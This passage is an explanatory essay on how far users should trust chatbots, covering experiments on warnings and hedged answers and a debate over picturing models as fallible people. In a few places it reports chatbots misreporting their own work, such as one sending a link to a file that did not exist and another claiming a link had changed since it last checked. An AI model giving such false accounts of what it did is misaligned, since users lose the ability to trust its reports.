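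The group that read no figure gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate but followed its wrong recommendations most often. They seem to have known roughly how fallible the AI was but not used that knowledge when it was wrong. But they gave their estimates at the end, so they may not have known this while they were still making decisions.

A warning without figures also worked. In a second experiment, with 198 people, those who read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased followed about 17% of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 30% among those who had not read this. The two groups' estimates of the AI's error rate did not differ significantly (24% and 21%), so the warning may have worked by making people look more carefully rather than by changing how often they thought the AI was wrong.

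Looking carefully was enough in this task because the picture contained the answer. Participants knew the rule and could see which colour was more common, so checking took a second or two. The AI's mistakes also all occurred on one kind of sample, which people could learn to recognise. An invented reference gives the researcher nothing comparable to look at, so a warning would help her only if it led her to check the library catalogue.

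Even in this favourable setting, the warning did not remove the harm. In a third experiment, people who had the AI's recommendations and a warning still made more errors than people who sorted the samples without AI.

In the first experiment, people who followed more of the AI's wrong recommendations tended to rate it as more helpful (a correlation of 0.46), and the result was similar in the second experiment. A company that judged its product by such ratings could easily mistake misplaced trust for quality.

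### Uncertainty stated answer by answer

A general warning applies to every answer, so it doesn't help the researcher choose which 20 of her 100 answers to check. A chatbot could help by saying how sure it is of each answer. If it expressed doubt about 20 answers, and those 20 contained 8 of the 10 errors, she could check only those and lose 100 minutes.

People respond to such wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on a model's answers after different introductory phrases.

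| How the answer began | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so small differences mean little. But the difference between "not sure" and "sure" is very large. People treated an unsure answer almost as if it were wrong. If the researcher rejected all 20 doubtful answers without checking them, she would avoid 8 errors but discard 12 right answers.

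In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested how an AI's expressions of uncertainty affected people answering medical questions. When the AI began its answers with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more answers right, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Participants could consult other sources. Yazan and colleagues report that those who searched the web agreed less blindly and were more accurate, but that people with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it. The AI was an older system, and a better one might have given people an advantage.

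In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration more directly by comparing a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations were no more accurate, but they made people more confident. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's trust matched the model's accuracy more closely, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

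Hedging is the most direct approach to the problem, but it works only if the hedges fall on the wrong answers. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. If a chatbot hedged everything, its hedges would be no more informative than a general disclaimer, and people would probably learn to ignore them.

Stated uncertainty also changes what people expect at the moment it matters. If the chatbot had said it was unsure whether the researcher's article existed, she would have had a specific reason to search for it before relying on it.

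### What happens to frustration

These experiments were designed to measure trust, agreement and accuracy, not frustration. Most participants had little to be frustrated about, because believing a false answer had almost no consequences for them. Crolic's experiment with an angry customer and a camera shop came closer, since it measured people's reactions after a warning, but those reactions were ratings of the company, unrelated to spotting false answers.

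Better calibration does not necessarily mean less frustration. A user who accepts all 100 answers may discover only 3 of the 10 errors, because she never traces the other problems back to the chatbot. A user who checks the right 20 answers catches at least 8 falsehoods, but discovers each one within 2 minutes and loses a third as much time overall. The second user will be more frustrated than the first if frustration depends mainly on how many falsehoods people notice, and less frustrated if it depends mainly on how much time they know they have lost.

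## Should users think of a model as a fallible person?

Thinking of a chatbot as a fallible person helps users expect mistakes, but it is a poor guide to where those mistakes will occur. A researcher who knows from a colleague that a confident speaker can be wrong can apply that lesson to the chatbot. But she may also expect the chatbot to make mistakes only on hard questions, to sound unsure when it guesses, and to remember what she tells it. Experts disagree about whether the comparison does more good than harm, partly because they are often arguing about different things.

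### A human face, a mind and a rule of thumb

A company can make a chatbot look human by giving it a name or a face, or by having it write "I". A user can believe that a chatbot has a mind. A user can also predict what a chatbot will do by asking what a person would do, without believing anything about its mind.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call humanlike design "anthropomimesis" and keep "anthropomorphism" for the way people interpret a system. The rule of thumb that users should think of a model as a fallible person is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well. A chess player takes this stance when she says that her computer wants her queen. Dennett regarded such talk as a useful fiction,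 so she need not believe that the computer really wants anything.

A customer can chat with Jamie, the camera shop's chatbot, and see only a menu with a face, while someone else can become convinced that there is a mind behind a plain text box. The researcher can tell herself to treat the chatbot like her bluffing colleague and still regard it as only a program.

Users who adopt this rule of thumb may find it hard not to start believing it. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move and described pursuit, conflict and escape. They suggest that fluent text has a similar effect, which they call "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Knowing that a chatbot is a program may not stop people from responding to it as if it had a mind.

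### The case for picturing a person

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is probably the best-known advocate of thinking of a model as a person. In *On the necessity of a sin*, a 2024 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he recommends thinking of AI as "like an alien person" as a rule of thumb. He also writes that current systems have no consciousness, emotions or sense of self, and that he means words such as "thinks" metaphorically.

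He mainly argues that people who expect AI to behave like ordinary software will use it badly. Ordinary software repeats a process consistently and calculates exactly. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and their faults, such as making up information, false confidence and occasional laziness, seem to him more like a person's. He thinks managers and teachers are often the best users because they have practice spotting and correcting other people's mistakes.

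Mollick gives an example similar to the invented reference. He asked GPT-4 for an animated image that zoomed in on a dog, and it replied that this was impossible. After he gave it a pep talk, it sent him a link to a file that did not exist. Mollick treated the link like an excuse from an employee. He told GPT-4 that it hadn't written any code and should just do it, and it produced the animation. Someone who thought of GPT-4 as a calculator might have given up at the first reply or wasted time looking for the file.

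He also suggests that an obviously fake personality could make AI safer. He argues that people aren't used to computers making errors, but they know not to completely trust a stressed-out intern. This applies the expectancy-violation explanation to chatbot design. It is still a guess, because the experiments with Jamie and Gerd Müller gave chatbots human names without introducing them as beginners, and Jamie's name and face raised people's expectations.

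Mollick still defended thinking of AI as a person in June 2026, in One Useful Thing's *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*. He writes that AIs aren't people, but they often act enough like people for this to be a good mental model. He had several AI models check the facts in his new book, and also read every paper and citation himself. Many authors would check less if a trusted human assistant had already checked the facts.

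In *Software Is Changing (Again)* (2025), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, describes language models as "people spirits", or partly random simulations of people. He says they acquire a humanlike but uneven psychology from human writing. They can recall far more than any individual, but they also make things up, have little self-knowledge, and make mistakes that hardly any human would. One of his examples is a well-known error of older models, which insisted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

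Karpathy only partly agrees with Mollick, though. In a 2024 post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that asking an AI is like asking the average data labeller, whose answers models learn to imitate. In December 2025, he advised people to think of models as simulators rather than entities. He said there is no "you" to ask for an opinion, so it is better to ask the model which people would be good at exploring a topic and what they would say.

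Karpathy's more recent remarks show how uneven these abilities can be. In April 2026, according to Willison, he contrasted OpenAI's free voice mode, which fumbled simple questions, with its best paid coding model, which could reorganise a whole code base in an hour. He attributed the coding model's progress partly to training on tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Customers see both products as OpenAI's work, but they ran on different models, and a good or bad experience with one is a poor guide to the other.

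Even someone who has described these faults in detail can stop looking for them. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy on the coding tools of late 2025. They kept producing good work until he could not remember when he had last corrected them, and he "just trusted the system more and more". His trust may well have been justified, since the tools had improved a great deal, but it was based on their results rather than on an understanding of what they are.

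### The case against it

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the resemblance between human and machine errors is superficial. In *Humans versus Machines*, he writes that people say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think, and sometimes because they are ill or on drugs. A language model has no ego or financial interest to lie for, and it produces true and false statements by the same process.

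This objection applies even to a user who knows that a chatbot has no mind. If its errors have different causes from a colleague's, they may occur in different places and need different remedies, so she will predict them badly.

Mollick could reply that a rule of thumb can work without describing the mechanism. A gardener who says that a plant "wants" more light will put it in the right place. The rule has to be judged by its predictions, and some of these are better than others.

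Marcus also writes that language models never check their facts and cannot check their own work. This is no longer true of many chatbots, which can search for an article and open the journal's page. Lin considers it a misconception that next-word prediction fully explains what a chatbot does, because tools can change what the complete system does. But chatbots do not always use their tools, and when they don't, Marcus's account still describes the problem fairly well.

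The linguist Emily Bender co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". Lin explains that the phrase was shorthand for a broader critique, though people often use it as a complete theory of language models. The critique covered the scale of the models, the origin of their training text and the harm that synthetic humanlike text can do, as well as the claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning.

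Bender's concern therefore includes the people who build and describe these systems. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) cites a later study by Nanna Inie, Bender and two colleagues on how humanlike descriptions of technical systems influence trust. The study's title refers to moving from "AI" to "probabilistic automation". The case for plainer words is that users who hear that a program "knows" things have the wrong idea of it before they type a question.

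"Probabilistic" is a good word for the researcher because it implies that some answers will be wrong even when nothing has broken. "Automation" may be less helpful, since some people expect automation to be nearly perfect. Neither word helps her decide what to do next, but thinking of the model as an intern at least suggests giving clear instructions and checking the work.

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (2025), worry that a rule of thumb can become a belief over time. In their account, people start by talking as if a system had some ability, then act as if it did, and end up believing that it does. After one correct answer, a user may say the chatbot "understood" that ants and termites are not closely related. Later she may say it understood this like an entomologist, and then trust its advice about the hornets' nest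 on her porch.

Ferrario and colleagues call it a social misattribution when a user gives a chatbot a social role that requires abilities it lacks. They compare chatbots with chairs, which designers make for sitting but people also use to block doors. Developers design a language model to predict the next token, but people use it as a tutor, a therapist or an expert. Some of these uses require more than the design can support, and trust is unwarranted when it does not rest on the system's real capabilities.

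People make the same mistake about one another. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a popular entomology teacher, Mr X, whose school asks him to teach the history of music. He plays the clarinet and reads a few books over the summer, but does not learn enough. He still persuades his students that he is an expert through his confident manner, vague but credible answers and good reputation. This is a problem for Mollick's advice, because a user who thinks of a model as a person may trust it the way the students trust Mr X.

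The advice therefore depends heavily on users remembering that the person is fallible. If the researcher thinks of the chatbot as a bluffing colleague and acts accordingly, she will check its answers more. But after 50 good answers, she may well start treating it as an expert without noticing. Ferrario and colleagues argue from theory and examples and say the phenomenon needs thorough empirical study, so it is unclear how often a user's rule of thumb turns into a belief. They also allow that people may sometimes need such attributions to work with chatbots at all.

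Their argument is weaker when they say that chatbots cannot be experts because they lack understanding, curiosity and perseverance. The researcher mainly needs to know whether the references are real. If a chatbot had a long record of giving real ones, the researcher's trust in its references would be based on what it can do, even if it lacked those virtues.

### An actor with no fixed part

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, tries to describe chatbots in everyday language without assuming they have minds. In 2023 he, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that a chatbot plays a character. It is more like an improv performer than an actor with a script, because it is not fixed to one character in advance. Many characters could fit the conversation at first, and each exchange rules some out.

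Suppose the researcher asks for a study on night shifts and memory. In response, the model plays the character of a knowledgeable assistant, who would give a reference, so the model produces one. The character "knows" the article the way an actor playing a doctor "knows" the diagnosis. If the researcher asks again in a new conversation, the model starts the performance afresh and may cite a different article.

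Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds offered the idea that a chatbot plays a character as an "antidote to anthropomorphism". A year later, according to *LLMorphism* (2026), Shanahan warned that talking with a chatbot can create the illusion of being with a thinking creature. In his view, people can still use words such as "knows" and "believes" as long as they apply them to the character.

Ferrario and colleagues reply that role play causes the problem, because a convincing performance leads people to credit the performer with real expertise, especially when a company has already given the chatbot a role such as empathetic psychiatrist. They are probably right about how people react, but Shanahan can still be right that the chatbot is performing. Theatregoers don't mistake an actor for a real doctor, because they know they are watching a play. Chatbot users get no such reminder, so they have to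 keep in mind for themselves that the chatbot is playing a role.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude describes the model as a new kind of entity that can differ from both humans and the AI of fiction. According to Willison, Karpathy has similarly said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. Karpathy considers models a different kind of intelligence because they learn by imitating what people have put on the internet, while animal brains were shaped by evolution.

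Developers also describe assistants in more familiar terms. Ferrario and colleagues quote a Google DeepMind definition of advanced assistants as artificial agents that plan and carry out actions for a user, but also the company's hope that they will do the human jobs of creative partner, research analyst and tutor.

The best argument for calling a model a new kind of entity is that the phrase doesn't lead users to false predictions, but it gives them no basis for any other predictions either. A user who hears only that Claude is something new has learned nothing about whether its references exist, and will probably fall back on what she knows about people or machines. Lin's middle position is more useful because it treats models as simulators of conversation and task performance. Lin recommends describing a system's abilities one task at a time and not taking fluency as evidence of beliefs.

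### Trying the rule on the invented reference

Suppose the researcher decides to treat the chatbot as a well-read colleague who sometimes bluffs.

She will correctly expect the model to be wrong sometimes. This prediction would have been the most help in saving her half an hour, because it gives her a reason to check the catalogue before relying on a reference.

She will also expect to be able to ask the chatbot to check its answer, as a colleague would check a reference by finding the article. A chatbot with a search tool can do much the same, and she can open the page it found. Without a search tool, it has nothing to check against and may even withdraw a right answer. She therefore needs to know whether it has looked anything up.

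If a user expects a chatbot to make mistakes where a person would, she will look in the wrong places. Suppose it gives her ten explanations of how sleep affects memory, one of which is wrong, and ten references, four of which are invented. She has time to check ten items. She checks the explanations, because a well-read colleague would find them harder than copying out references, and finds one of the five errors when she could have found four by checking the references.

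A chatbot's tone is a weak guide to its certainty, since many wrong answers come without a hedge. Lin explains that the familiar "assistant voice" comes largely from the instructions and settings a product adds and is not intrinsic to the model. Unlike a colleague's hesitation, which may come from doubt, a chatbot's caution may come from its maker's house style.

The rule works poorly when she asks the chatbot how it knew something. A colleague usually has some memory of where he read something, even if he lies about it. A chatbot that made up an article can just as easily make up how it found it. The laptop user's chatbot did this when it said a link had changed since it last checked. Karpathy thinks models' self-knowledge has improved but is still insufficient. If the chatbot did search, the list of pages it opened is better evidence than its own account.

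Finally, she will expect the chatbot to remember the correction. Microsoft's *Why one expert says AI is like the world's greatest intern* repeats Mollick's advice to think of AI as an intern, and recommends pointing out errors so that it can "learn and improve". But a correction does not normally change the model, so the chatbot may make the same mistake in her next conversation.

Karpathy compares this with the films *Memento* and *50 First Dates*, whose main characters keep losing their recent memories. He points out that a colleague gradually learns how an organisation works, but a language model does not do so by itself. The researcher can get round this by saving an instruction to look up every reference, which will help her more than telling the chatbot that one particular article does not exist.

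She could fix the rule by adding exceptions. The colleague would then be well read but bad at copying references, as calm when wrong as when right, unable to say where he learned anything, and forgetful of most conversations. This is more accurate, but nobody has a colleague like that, so the comparison no longer works as a shortcut.

### Calculator, search engine or actor

In a 2023 post that Willison noted, Mollick himself warned that many analogies for AI, especially for language models, do more harm than good. The choice of analogy affects what the researcher does when she can't find the article.

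| Image | What she expects of the reference | What she does when she can't find it | Where the image works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | It is right unless the machine is broken | Gives up on the chatbot | Sums that the chatbot does by running code |
| Search engine | The article exists, but may be poor | Tries other catalogues | Answers with links she can open |
| Bluffing colleague | The article exists, but he may not have read it | Tries another year or spelling | Deciding whether to check at all |
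| Actor | It suits the part, whether or not it exists | Stops searching sooner | Answers given without a search |

If she thought of the chatbot as a search engine or a colleague, she would keep searching, because a catalogue record or a half-remembered title normally belongs to something real. Thinking of it as an actor fits the invented reference best, because it allows for a fully detailed article that doesn't exist.

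But the image of an actor playing a doctor would mislead the researcher about right answers. Such an actor usually knows no medicine, while the best models answer most factual questions correctly, even difficult ones. If she took the image literally, she would reject a lot of good information.

Current chatbots can also switch between these ways of working within one conversation. A chatbot may run code to calculate an average, search the web for a recent study, and then add a reference without looking it up. The researcher would do better to consider how it produced each answer than to rely on one analogy for the whole program. She may not always be able to tell, but many chatbots show when they have run code or opened a page.

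### Whose job is it to prevent the error?

Asking users to be forgiving could excuse developers too easily. Marcus makes a similar point to people who build AI, writing that human error does not remove or fix the limitations of the current approach. A company that sells a faulty product should not be able to answer complaints by saying that nobody is perfect.

Ferrario and colleagues add that companies help create the roles that users then take seriously. Some companies have hired professional writers to give their assistants personality. The researchers hold that designers, developers and users share a duty to guard against roles the systems cannot fill. Otherwise a company could profit from a chatbot that sounds like an expert, then ask users to be as patient with its errors as they would be with a beginner's.

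Developers also have far more control than users over how often a model gives wrong answers. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as o4-mini did, mainly because it declined to answer more questions. A user could not have reduced o4-mini's errors that much by thinking about it differently.

Users can expect a model to make errors without excusing them. When Mollick compares a model to an intern, he is telling people to supervise it, not to be nice about its mistakes. Comparing the model to a person need not shield the company from blame either. If an agency sent the researcher a temporary assistant who invented sources, she would complain to the agency even if she liked the assistant. She would still have to check the sources before publishing, because her readers rely on her rather than on the agency.

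This reply defends the rule of thumb but not every design built on it. A chatbot that introduces itself as an eager intern invites sympathy as well as caution, and the company may want the sympathy. If the chatbot instead said plainly that it had not looked up a reference, the researcher would have a reason to check it without being asked to be indulgent.

Ferrario and colleagues recommend that providers publish guidance, with examples, on which roles a chatbot can and cannot fill. They also recommend "frictional design", which makes people stop and think before they accept an output. A chatbot could, for instance, hold back a full reference until it had found the article, or make the user click to see a reference that it had not looked up. This would slow down people who only wanted a starting point, and annoy some of them, but it would not depend on users understanding the chatbot correctly.
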